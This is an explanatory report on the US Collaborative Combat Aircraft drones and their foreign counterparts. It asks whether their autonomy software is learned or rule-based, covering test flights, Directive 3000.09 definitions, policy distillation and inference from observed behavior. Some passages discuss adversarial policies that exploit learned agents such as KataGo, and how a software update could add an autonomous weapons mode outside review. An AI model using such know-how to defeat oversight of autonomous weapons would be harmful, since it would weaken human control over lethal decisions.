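The designation "YFQ-44A" identifies an airframe but not its behavior. Two of these jets could fly with different companies' software, and each could have different software installed the next day, which would make it harder to determine how a jet behaves by inspecting the aircraft alone.

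### What the test flights established

For each American program, the main public claim supports a narrower conclusion than a reader might draw from it:

| Program | Public claim | What it establishes | What it leaves open about learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyborg, 2021 | Two drones coordinated their flight inside geofences | The software reacted to position and to messages | Whether any function was trained |
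| YFQ-44A, first flight | It executed a mission plan without stick and throttle | Nobody flew it by remote control | Everything, since a list of waypoints would be enough |
| Sidekick | It carried out an operator's commands for over four hours | It can control another company's aircraft | How it turned each command into maneuvers |
| Hivemind | It reroutes around no-fly zones and responds to unexpected conditions | Its behavior is not purely scripted | Whether a trained model does any of this on a CCA |
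| Lattice | It completed the same test points as Hivemind | It can perform the same planned tasks | The method behind every function |

The YFQ-44A first flew on October 31, 2025. An Anduril spokesperson told Janes that an operator launched it by pressing a button and supervised the flight. The Air Force gave few details of what the aircraft did.

The "mission plan" that the jet executed in October was probably a route people had prepared in advance. In a February 2026 release, which ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* reproduces, Anduril described months of simulation before "our first mission autonomy flight". The October flight must therefore have relied on flight autonomy, which Anduril says covers takeoff, waypoints and landing. Flying a new jet this way is difficult engineering, but it doesn't require a trained model.

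General Atomics began more cautiously, with operators flying the YFQ-42A from a ground station on its first flight in August 2025. Sidekick first controlled the aircraft in February 2026. An operator on the ground switched on the autonomy mode and sent commands, which Sidekick interpreted and passed to the aircraft. General Atomics reported that the aircraft executed them "with high accuracy", which describes how closely it followed commands. It would be more informative to know how much the commands left the software to decide, since "fly to this point" leaves far less than "find the radar in this area".

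Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A later that month. The aircraft took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and worked through a series of test points, the tasks engineers plan for a flight. The team then switched in flight to Lattice, Anduril's own mission autonomy software. Lattice completed the same test points, and the aircraft returned to base.

The YFQ-44A flight is strong evidence that A-GRA works as intended. It could also have been a very good test of the software, because both programs flew the same aircraft through the same tasks, in what must have been nearly the same weather. If Anduril had published the flight paths, outsiders could have compared how the two programs handled each task. But the public learned only that both programs completed the tasks and that Hivemind "performed as expected", according to Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's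 fighter programs.

The tasks may have been fairly simple. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use these aircraft, compared the early flights to teaching a student pilot to stay in their space, fly and avoid other aircraft. Programmers have been writing rules for all three tasks for decades. Anduril described the test points as complex and representative of future missions, so the two accounts differ at least in emphasis.

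In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). A YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay in November. Both aircraft fired at a "digital target", which existed only as data, so neither shot tested whether the aircraft could find or recognize a real enemy.

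Meanwhile, the YFQ-44A began flying with crewed fighters. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported in September that Anduril was still working toward a true teaming demonstration. In October, Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reported that an F-22 had taken tactical control of the drone in flight. The test is very important for the wingman concept, but it does not show whether the drone's software is rule-based or learned, because a fighter pilot can direct either kind in the same way.

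Both aircraft are due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026. An Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would "provide limited details" afterward but would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes beforehand (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

### Six vendors and one primary supplier

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of both aircraft and bought their mission autonomy under separate contracts. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies in the software pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. The Air Force had never confirmed Anduril as one of the original five competitors, and the company had paid to develop Lattice itself. A-GRA allowed Anduril to re-enter the competition, because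 the company only had to show that its software worked through the standard connection.

Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. That phase should end around December 2026, and the Air Force plans to pick a primary provider by summer 2027. But for six years it can buy licenses from any company in the pool, so it might never settle on one program for the whole fleet. The Air Force wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

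The Air Force chose the three funded companies for their ability to meet its schedule and cost targets. A vendor earns the full license fee only if its software gives pilots a combat capability that meets their needs, and the pilots' feedback helps determine the price. A company could therefore earn the full fee with either a behavior tree or a neural network, if the software performed well enough. This is a sensible way to buy software, but it gives vendors no reason to tell the public which method they used. The Air Force may know much more from its own testing.

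### What "semi-autonomous" means

Contractors and the Pentagon use "semi-autonomous" to answer different questions. Anduril told Janes that the first flight was semi-autonomous because no human was "flying the aircraft behind the scenes with a stick and throttle". In Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Anduril's meaning concerns who flies the aircraft, and the directive's concerns who chooses what to attack:

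| Example | Anduril's sense | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| A remote pilot flies a jet, picks an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it | Not semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| A drone flies itself and attacks the aircraft that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| A drone flies itself and picks its own targets while a supervisor watches, ready to stop it | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
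| An unarmed YFQ-44A makes its first flight | Semi-autonomous | Outside the directive |

"On the loop" causes the same confusion. UK Defence Journal's *New American fighter drone begins flight testing* reports that Anduril described the operator as "on the loop" during the YFQ-44A's taxi and flight tests. For an armed drone, the phrase usually describes a person who can stop an attack, but in these tests the operator was supervising the flying.

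The two contractors seem to define "semi-autonomous" differently. General Atomics had already made push-button takeoffs and landings with flight autonomy, which would satisfy Anduril's definition. Yet General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* calls the February flight with Sidekick the YFQ-42A's "first semi-autonomous airborne mission". The company apparently reserved the term for flights with mission autonomy. Anduril's claim to have made the first semi-autonomous flight of a CCA therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

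The missile tests made the directive's meaning relevant. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests showed that the aircraft "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". "Parameters" here means limits that a pilot sets, not the learned values in a neural network.

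These two statements are compatible if the pilot picks a target and approves the shot, and the aircraft then handles the steps that lead to launch. In that case, the weapon would be semi-autonomous under the directive. The statements would conflict if the pilot specified only an area and a type of aircraft, because the drone would then choose its own targets. The promise of a human decision for every release makes the first reading much more likely.

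The promise still concerns how the Air Force will use the aircraft, not everything its software could do. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. When mission autonomy software is replaceable, an update could add such a mode to an aircraft that had none, so officials would have to classify the aircraft together with a particular version of its software.

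### What vendors reveal about Hivemind, Sidekick and Lattice

Shield AI discloses the most about its software's structure. Its *Hivemind Enterprise* lists pre-built behaviors and separate components for object tracking, task planning, behavior planning and motion planning. A planner is a program that searches possible actions for a sequence that reaches a goal. It can produce a route that nobody wrote in advance without being trained.

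A demonstration in Singapore is a good example. Shield AI's *Building Mission Autonomy for the Future of Singapore's Airpower* describes a small aircraft on a search-and-rescue exercise with two search zones on either side of restricted airspace. It found nothing in the first zone, flew around the restricted area, located the object in the second zone and returned to base. Shield AI presents this as proof that Hivemind can adapt. A short hand-written program could have the same effect:

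```
search zone 1
if object not found:
    route = shortest path to zone 2 that avoids restricted area
    fly route
    search zone 2
return to base
```

The "route" line calls a planner. Reliable methods for finding shortest paths have existed since the 1950s, so only the search for the object, which requires recognizing it, would clearly benefit from a trained model. Singapore's own engineers used Hivemind's tools to design and refine mission behaviors, which suggests that people specify at least some of the structure by hand. However, engineers could also "design" a behavior by choosing a reward and training a network.

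Other evidence suggests that the Hivemind software on the YFQ-44A learned its tactics. Shield AI trained its X-62A agents with reinforcement learning, and the company's *From Concept to Combat* (2024) says that all its projects, including the X-62A dogfighting, start from the same Hivemind development kit. But the shared kit doesn't establish that the YFQ-44A's tactics were learned, since one team might use it to train a neural network and another to assemble planners and rules.

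Hivemind is most plausibly a hybrid of learned and hand-written software. Shield AI's *Hivemind Solutions* mentions run-time assurance components, which engineers usually write by hand. How much of the CCA version is learned remains unknown, and the company's dogfighting record shows only that it has the skill to train a learned system.

Collins's wording suggests that its tactics are hand-written. RTX's *Collins Collaborative Mission Autonomy is ready today*, which covers the product line that Sidekick belongs to, promises "certifiable and standardized" tactics that make the software predictable. In 2024 Valpiani saw no pathway to certify machine-learned control of an aircraft, so a company that wanted certifiable tactics would have good reason to write them as rules. Collins also advertises easy integration with other companies' advances in AI and machine learning, which suggests that these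 are something a customer might add.

The same page complicates this reading because it also advertises "novel behaviors" when circumstances change and "explainable AI" decisions. Either a planner that combines standard tactics in a new order or a learned policy could produce novel behavior. At Sidekick's launch, a Collins vice president spoke of self-organizing teams of aircraft with "AI-driven capability" (Cushman, 2025, *Collins Aerospace's Sidekick CMA software brings collaboration to manned, unmanned platforms*). A rule-based core with optional learned parts would fit all of these statements, but they are marketing copy, so the inference is weak.

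Collins adds that it designed the software to meet Directive 3000.09's requirements for testing and validation. The directive applies to weapons with either learned or hand-written software, so this doesn't show which kind Collins uses.

Lattice is the hardest to classify. Shane Arnott, an Anduril senior vice president, told the Australian outlet EX2 that it was created to help humans deal with a much more complex battlespace. The software senses a vehicle's surroundings and gives people a framework for making high-level decisions. Like Levin's account of the first flight, this describes how people and machines divide the work. Anduril's release on the two-vendor flight covers Lattice's funding and goals but doesn't mention a planner, behavior tree or training method.

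Press coverage can make all three products sound more like learning systems than the evidence supports. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that "AI systems can learn to fly different platforms", as human pilots do. Moving the software to a new aircraft may mean that engineers spend a few weeks connecting and testing it. A learned policy might also need retraining, but the phrase doesn't show that this happens. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, spoke more precisely of vendors changing their mission autonomy over time. He was describing updates from the ground, which can improve a set of rules as easily as a neural network.

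Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, why the autonomy acted as it did on a flight. This would add a learned component without changing how the aircraft decides. The proposal would work best if the mission autonomy is a state machine, the software that least needs explaining, because the model could find the answer in a log of which conditions were true. A neural network's log would show inputs and outputs but no reason, and the model might supply one that sounds convincing but is wrong.

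### Wingmen outside the United States

Australia, Turkey and China have wingman programs of their own, and their best-known public claims leave similar gaps:

| Program | Public claim | What it establishes | What it leaves open about learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Boeing Australia) | It flew a predetermined route on its first flight in 2021; in December 2025 it shot down a target drone | It can follow a plan and, with crewed aircraft, complete a real missile engagement | Whether any trained model helped to choose its maneuvers |
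| Kızılelma (Baykar, Turkey) | In late 2025 it shot down a jet-powered target, and two of the aircraft flew in close formation autonomously | It can engage a real target and hold its position relative to another drone | Whether a trained model or a hand-written control law kept the spacing |
| FH-97A (China) | State media presented it in 2022 as a sensor, weapons carrier and intelligent assistant for pilots | The roles its developers intended | What the software does in flight, as well as how |

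Boeing said that the MQ-28 flew a predetermined route on its first flight, an unusually clear description because such a route is close to a script. The company has also said that the aircraft uses artificial intelligence to fly with crewed fighters. Both descriptions can be true at different stages of testing, so the second is not evidence that the first flight used AI.

The missile shots by the MQ-28 and Kızılelma were harder tests than the American ones in one respect, because a person or system had to track a real target in the air. But radar operators tracked aircraft long before machine learning was common, and a hit shows that the sensors, people and software worked together, but not what each contributed.

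Baykar's formation flight sounds more like a feat of intelligence, yet a basic version needs only a short formula. The following drone could set its speed by

v = v_L + k(d − d₀)

where v_L is the leader's speed, d is the distance to the leader, d₀ is the desired distance and k controls how strongly the drone corrects an error. If the gap is 60 meters when it should be 50, and k is 0.1 per second, the drone at first flies 1 meter per second faster than the leader, and this extra speed shrinks toward zero as the gap closes to 50 meters. Real formation flying also has to cope with turns, turbulence and delayed measurements, which makes the control law longer but doesn't force engineers to train one. Hobbs and colleagues planned to give the same task to a neural network in their hypothetical test with the X-62A.

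The Chinese claim is the least informative of the three. "Intelligent" is at least as vague as "AI-enabled", and state media used it when listing jobs the drone was supposed to do. Those jobs don't show what kind of software it runs, since a sensor carrier could fly a fixed route, and a pilot's assistant could be anything from a program that follows a few spoken commands to a trained model that proposes tactics.

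## Can behavior alone show whether it was learned?

Behavior alone can't prove that a military system learned what it does. Engineers can write rules that reproduce any finite record of behavior, and they can train a neural network to imitate hand-written rules. Observation can still make one explanation more likely than the other, and it can rule out a fixed script. Observation is therefore worth attempting for programs such as the American wingmen, whose flights are public but whose decision-making methods are not.

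### Why different software can behave the same way

Suppose an observer tracks a patrolling drone through 1,000 encounters with other aircraft and records N pairs of observation and response, from (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N). A programmer could reproduce the whole record with one rule for each pair:

```
if observation = s1:  do a1
if observation = s2:  do a2
...
```

If the same observation led to different responses on different occasions, the programmer could add a counter that numbers the encounters. The resulting program would be rule-based even if the original drone ran a trained network. It would probably be useless in encounter 1,001, but the record doesn't cover that encounter.

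The mathematician Edward Moore proved a general version of this in 1956 for finite-state machines. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that the transitions in a finite record could be all the rules of a small machine or only some of the rules of a larger one. An observer can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. A drone that has turned toward intruders 1,000 times could still have a state in which it turns away.

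The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could match in everything they do, and everything they would do in other circumstances, yet process information differently. The paper is about intelligence, but the point also applies to drones. If a network had learned a set of turn rules exactly, no number of flights would distinguish it from a program written with those rules.

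Engineers can train a network to closely imitate hand-written rules using ordinary supervised learning. They would run the rules on a million simulated situations, record the bank angle for each and train the network on the pairs. The rules might jump from level flight to a 45-degree bank when the bearing passes 5 degrees. A network built from smooth functions would pass through the angles in between, perhaps as the bearing went from 4.9 to 5.1 degrees. An observer would struggle to detect this difference in an aircraft that takes a second or so to roll.

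These arguments show only what is possible. A contractor is unlikely to write a separate rule for every moment of 1,000 flights, so it matters whether a compact set of rules can do the same job as a network.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

Policy distillation trains a simpler model to imitate an existing policy. The simpler model is often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the bearing above 5 degrees?", that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that works in four steps:

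1. The trained network performs the task while a program records its observations and actions.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree performs the task. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and the program records what the network would have done in each.
4. The program adds the new examples, fits another tree and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

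Without the third step, the tree would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

VIPER also concentrates on situations where a wrong action is expensive. It picks examples for the next tree in proportion to the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from situation s. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the first action is a and the network then takes over, and "min" picks the worst possible action. Suppose a drone flying near the ground can expect a reward of 80, but the worst action would cause a crash and a total of −100. The weight is the difference, 180. At high altitude, the worst action might only reduce the total from 80 to 78, so the weight is 2. The program would pick the low-altitude example 90 times as often.

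Bastani and colleagues tested the method on simple games and simulated machines:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| A simplified version of the video game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Make a simulated two-legged robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The weighting made the tree much smaller; without it, a perfect score at Atari Pong took 7,967 nodes. The network and the tree both won every point at Pong, even though the network worked from screen images and the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle.

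An equal score doesn't mean equal behavior, since two players can both win 21–0 with different movements. Later researchers have also measured fidelity, the share of N test situations in which the tree T chooses the same action as the network π:

fidelity = (number of situations where T(xᵢ) = π(xᵢ)) / N

Fidelity and task performance are different measures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) monitored fidelity but judged its decision tree, which applied at most seven tests in sequence, mainly by whether it could keep a machine balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive trials.

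The closest of these experiments to a military task involves simulated drones. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents acting together. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) then used decision trees to copy networks that controlled teams of three to seven drones. The drones moved around a 20-by-20 grid, exchanged messages and tried to capture three targets. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time. Each tree had about 1,800 questions.

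This fidelity depended partly on quantities that the researchers had defined, such as the distance to the nearest target. When the trees received only the drones' raw observations, agreement was 78.2 percent.

Even with 97.9 percent agreement, the tree and the network can behave visibly differently. A full trial lasted 200 steps, so a drone controlled by the tree would depart from the network's choice about four times if the disagreements were evenly spread. But 68 percent of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, and only 7 percent when drones were close to colliding. A mathematical model of the trees predicted collisions in 0.3 percent of trials, against 0.2 percent for the networks themselves. It predicted the capture of all three targets in 43.8 percent of trials, against 48.2 percent for the networks. An observer with thousands of trials of each could tell them apart, but someone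 watching a single unknown team would not have the other kind for comparison.

Other distilled copies are much less faithful, and a larger copy isn't always better. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that switches connections in a power grid. A tree with 199 nodes agreed with the network's first choice in 78.3 percent of test situations. A random forest that combined the answers of 100 trees and had 190,628 nodes agreed in only 63.3 percent.

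These experiments show that rules of manageable size can sometimes match a network's performance and most of its choices, but they don't show this for a fighter aircraft, whose controls vary continuously and whose opponent fights back.

Distilled trees are also an awkward case for the definitions. A distilled tree looks like a list of hand-written rules, but its behavior is learned because training chose its questions and thresholds. If an engineer had typed in the same list, the result would be a rule-based system with identical behavior. The tree also may not be much easier to understand than the policy it was distilled from. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but a person can't work through the calculations of a very deep tree.

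### Six tests of an unknown system

An observer who can't prove how a system works can still look for behavior that is more common under one method than another. The tests differ greatly in how much access they need:

| Test | What it can separate | What it can't separate | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same set-up | Fixed responses from partly random ones | Deterministic rules from a frozen network | Testers who control both aircraft |
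| Vary the set-up slightly | Sudden changes of response from gradual ones | Smoothed rules from a network | Testers with time for many runs |
| Present a new situation | A script from software that reacts | A hand-written planner from a learned policy | Testers; an enemy could try a crude version |
| Look for tactics outside doctrine | Conventional tactics from unusual ones | Programmed doctrine from learned doctrine | Anyone with good footage |
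| Measure reaction time and aim | A machine from a remote human pilot | Rules from learning | A remote observer with precise tracking data |
| Compare behavior before and after an update | A small edit from a widespread change | Retraining from a replacement program | Someone who can fly both versions |

**Repeating the set-up.** Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* that the hand-made opponents in fighter simulators are often unsatisfactory because they are predictable and don't adapt. Armon Toubman, who studied such opponents at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, told the journalist Nieke Roos that a hand-written script always makes the aircraft move the same way.

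Programmers tend to write predictable rules, but rules can also produce varied behavior. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) documents a language for writing air combat rules that includes a random-number function. Since rules and learned policies can both be random or deterministic, whether a system repeats its behavior exactly or varies it is not strong evidence of which method produced it.

A remote observer can't properly test whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions, because the wind, the fuel load and the other aircraft's path change between flights. Even a deterministic system will respond to those changes.

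Testers could move the other aircraft's starting position by a tenth of a degree at a time and map where the response changes. A sudden change at exactly 5 degrees would suggest that a person wrote the rule, because people like round numbers and training would more likely produce a value like 4.83.

The evidence weakens if the programmer smoothed the rule or chose a threshold that is round only in other units. A network that selects from a short list of maneuvers will also switch suddenly. A decision tree distilled from a network would change behavior suddenly at odd values, which might at least suggest that a computer had picked the thresholds. Detecting these patterns takes thousands of controlled runs, but a remote observer might see only a dozen flights a year.

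One test is to present the system with a new situation. A script runs the same way regardless, a rule-based system usually falls back on a default action, and a neural network calculates some response even if its training included nothing similar. A sensible response does not show that the system is a network, because a hand-written planner could produce one too.

Failures are equally ambiguous evidence of whether behavior was learned. Bastani and colleagues found that their 31-node tree, despite its perfect score, could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen because the paddle oscillated. The original network did not have this fault. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, then proved that it could no longer lose. An observer who saw only the oscillation might easily have blamed strange training.

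Outsiders also don't know what is new to the system. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their safety results don't cover drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary, because the drones started at random positions in training. They could say this because they had designed the training. An enemy testing a new decoy would have to guess whether the drone's developers had already thought of it.

Looking for tactics outside doctrine requires only good footage and someone who knows the doctrine, but it can miss learned behavior because learned agents often end up with conventional tactics. DeMay and colleagues report that the tactics of the leading AlphaDogfight teams' algorithms came to resemble basic fighter maneuvers.

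A Brazilian experiment found the same in longer-range combat. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) used a behavior tree to control simulated F-16s. They replaced only its engagement branch with a learned policy and left collision avoidance, patrolling and the return to base hand-written. Training rewarded the position of the whole team without telling the agents to cooperate. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings recognized mutual support and coordinated maneuvers from their own training, so a doctrine test would have missed the learned component.

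Developers can also train a system to copy doctrine. Dantas and colleagues recorded a pilot in a simulator flying the same attack 30 times, each time climbing from low altitude, rolling and diving onto a ground target. Their best network accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in the pilot's commands when it received full flight data, and about 67 percent when it received only basic instrument readings. The behavior was learned in both cases, though an observer would see a textbook maneuver.

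An unusual tactic is stronger evidence of learning than a conventional one, but it can still mislead. After a learning agent discovers a maneuver, programmers may write it into a rule-based system. The damage rule that rewarded Heron's head-on attacks would also have encouraged a person writing rules to choose them.

In Toubman's work, a learning algorithm recombined small pieces of hand-written behavior into new opponents, so their behavior was only partly learned. Pilots flew against these and against fully hand-written opponents in a simulator, and five instructors rated the recordings. Toubman told Roos that the instructors judged the generated opponents to be at least as good as the hand-written ones. Ratings for the two groups of opponents were statistically equivalent on six of nine questions, including whether the behavior seemed intelligent. The instructors were not asked to guess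 which opponents a computer had generated, but the similar ratings suggest that they would have found it hard.

Very fast reactions suggest that a computer is in control, but they don't show how it chooses its actions. The hand-written rules in Toubman's simulator run 50 times a second, as often as Lockheed Martin's learned policies and about five times as often as Heron's winning agent.

Accurate aim depends heavily on the data. A hand-written formula for aiming at a moving target could also be very accurate if it had perfect data like that in the AlphaDogfight Trials, while a good network could miss if its data were poor.

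An engineer who raises a bearing threshold from 5 to 8 degrees changes behavior only in encounters where the bearing falls between those values. Retraining a network changes many parameters at once, so it may slightly alter responses in thousands of unrelated situations. Widespread small changes after an update would therefore be fairly good evidence of learning. This is an inference from how the two kinds of software store behavior, and it would fail if the developer had replaced the whole program, as Anduril's team did during a YFQ-44A flight.

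To compare an aircraft's behavior before and after an update, testers need to fly both versions in matching encounters. A remote observer usually doesn't know when an update took place and could mistake an ordinary rule for learning. In one of Toubman's scenarios, an aircraft with hand-written rules keeps its tactics after a win and picks a new set at random after a loss. It appears to learn from defeat, but its rules never change.

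### Misclassified images and adversarial policies

Some failures are stronger evidence of learning than any success, including some caused by adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made an image network label it a rifle from most angles. If a drone ignored a tank but attacked a patterned sheet, the most likely explanation would be a trained image network, because few engineers would write a recognition rule with that flaw. The mistake would not show how the drone chooses its maneuvers.

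Ordinary mistakes are weaker evidence of learning. A flare can draw away a missile that follows the rule of homing on the hottest point in view, which needs no training. Small changes in input can also switch a decision tree from one action to another. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs to their Pong-playing tree could shift before its action might change. At five random positions, the distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 units.

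That calculation took about three seconds for each position. For a comparable network, a specialized program took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Both calculations require access to the software itself, so a remote observer would have to search for weak points by trial and error.

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to exploit another agent's weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained such opponents to beat KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, in more than 97 percent of games. The opponents won by setting up positions in which KataGo made serious blunders, though they did not play well by normal standards. In 2024 members of the same group tested several defenses and found that newly trained opponents could still defeat each one.

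This combination of great skill and a bizarre, repeatable weakness is a good sign of a learned component. It can't show that the whole system is learned, since KataGo combines a trained network with a hand-written search procedure. Rule-based agents have exploitable weaknesses too. A pilot who worked out that an opponent always brakes when approached from behind could provoke the braking and take advantage of it.

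Training an adversarial policy takes many games against a copy of the target, which a military studying a foreign drone would not have. But the Go attack also worked against other programs, and human players learned to carry it out. An air force could therefore develop a trick against its own learned agents and try it on the foreign drone. If the trick worked, the drone's behavior would be more likely to have been learned, unless the trick also exploited a weakness that any software would share, such as a camera's poor view toward the sun.

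### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. If L means that the drone's behavior is learned, R that it is rule-based, and E is the evidence, then

P(L | E) / P(R | E) = [P(L) / P(R)] × [P(E | L) / P(E | R)]

The left side is the odds that the behavior was learned, given the evidence. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence, and the second is how many times as likely the evidence is if the behavior was learned as if it was rule-based. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

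Exact repetition is weak evidence of whether a drone follows rules or runs a frozen learned model. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and the probability that the drone repeats its maneuvers exactly is 0.95 if it follows rules and 0.90 if it runs a frozen model. After exact repeats are observed, the odds of learning become 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95 to 1, and the probability of rules rises from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

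Now suppose the drone uses a strange tactic that appears in 20 percent of comparable fights if its behavior is learned and 2 percent if it is rule-based. The tactic is ten times as likely if the behavior is learned, so even odds become 10 to 1, and the probability that the behavior is learned rises to 91 percent.

This conclusion is fragile, since an observer who started with only a 10 percent chance that the tactic was learned would end at 53 percent. Seeing the tactic twice in similar fights doesn't multiply the odds by ten again, because any deterministic system tends to repeat itself. The factor of ten is also very hard to estimate, because doing so would require many military systems whose methods are already known.

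Staging is a more serious problem, because a company can have the opponent fly an agreed path so that a scripted drone appears to respond, or publish only the best of many attempts. In an example involving cars, a Tesla engineer testified in 2022 that the company's 2016 self-driving video used a route mapped in advance, as Reuters later reported.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the organizers staged the drone's flight, whichever kind of software it normally uses, and that a staged flight would certainly include the strange tactic. The probabilities of seeing it become

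- under learning: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28
- under rules: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118

The tactic is now only 2.4 times as likely from a drone that learned its behavior as from a rule-based one, and the estimated probability of learning falls from 91 to 70 percent. A small suspicion of staging lowers the estimate this much because rule-based drones rarely show the tactic in unstaged flights, so staging would account for many of the cases in which they show it.

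A hidden remote pilot adds a third explanation. Suppose the observer initially gives this a 10 percent chance and divides the rest equally between learning and rules, and that a human would use the tactic as often as a learned agent:

| What the observer assumes | Learned | Rule-based | Hidden pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats, genuine flight | 49% | 51% | Excluded |
| Strange tactic, genuine flight | 91% | 9% | Excluded |
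| Strange tactic, 10% chance of staging | 70% | 30% | Excluded |
| Strange tactic, 10% initial chance of a hidden pilot | 76% | 8% | 17% |

Reaction time can help show whether a human is controlling a drone, but it can't separate rules from learning. People need roughly a fifth of a second to respond to something they see, and a radio link adds further delay. If a drone consistently responds to unexpected maneuvers within a twentieth of a second, a human is not making those particular decisions. A person could still be choosing the tactics while software handles the quick reactions. Cutting the radio link would be a better test, but only the operator or an enemy with a jammer could do it.

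### What observation can establish

Even when observers can't tell whether a behavior was learned, they can easily rule out a script if they, or someone they trust, control the other aircraft. Suppose that on each flight a coin toss after takeoff decides whether that aircraft comes from the left or the right, and the drone's team doesn't know the result. A scripted drone would turn the correct way half the time by luck, so its chance of doing so ten times in a row is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Ten correct turns would therefore make a fixed sequence very unlikely, though rules, learning and a hidden pilot would remain possible explanations.

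Observation can also establish a minimum for what a system can do, much as Moore's theorem lets an observer establish a minimum for a machine's number of states. If two drones have attacked a target from opposite sides without human help, other air forces have to prepare for that tactic. An officer planning next month's defense could need to know only that the drones can do this, because the preparation may be the same whether a behavior tree or a neural network coordinated the attack.

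Repeated success also puts a statistical limit on a drone's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long perfect record suggests that p is small. For example, a drone with a failure rate of 5 percent or more has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 60 trials without a failure. The calculation works for any kind of software and requires no knowledge of its code.

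Trial results are evidence only about conditions like those of the trials. Sixty interceptions in clear weather are poor evidence of how a drone will perform in fog, and a software update can make the whole record out of date. Observation also cannot reliably establish the most that the software can do. A drone that has never attacked without permission may be unable to do so, or its operators may not have switched on the mode that allows it.

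## What can documents, hardware and wreckage show?

Documents and hardware can sometimes show whether a system's behavior was learned or follows hand-written rules, because they may reveal how engineers built it. Flight records alone aren't enough to tell. The best evidence is the software together with its training records, but outsiders almost never see both, so they have to work from press releases, videos and, in wartime, wreckage.

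### From press releases to training records

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by what each can establish about a single function such as recognizing targets:

| Evidence | What it can establish about the function | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Someone claims that it exists | Anyone |
| Demonstration video | Something resembling it happened at least once | Anyone |
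| Budget or contract document | A customer paid for it, and sometimes for a particular method | Anyone, if it is public; otherwise officials and bidders |
| Technical paper | How the developers built one version | Anyone, if the developers publish |
| Test report | How often a particular version worked, and in what conditions | The developer, the customer and sometimes legislators |
| Recovered hardware | What a weapon in actual use carried | Whoever holds the wreckage |
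| Software with training records | Whether it was learned, and from what | The developer, and a customer whose contract requires it |

A press statement can be true but vague. A video shows a particular event, but the manufacturer chooses the footage. The Turkish state-owned manufacturer STM released a video of six Kargu attack drones making "autonomous formation flights" and striking "designated targets" (STM, 2025). The footage is evidence that the drones can attack together, but it can't show whether a trained model or a short formula kept them in formation. The word "designated" suggests that people had already chosen the targets.

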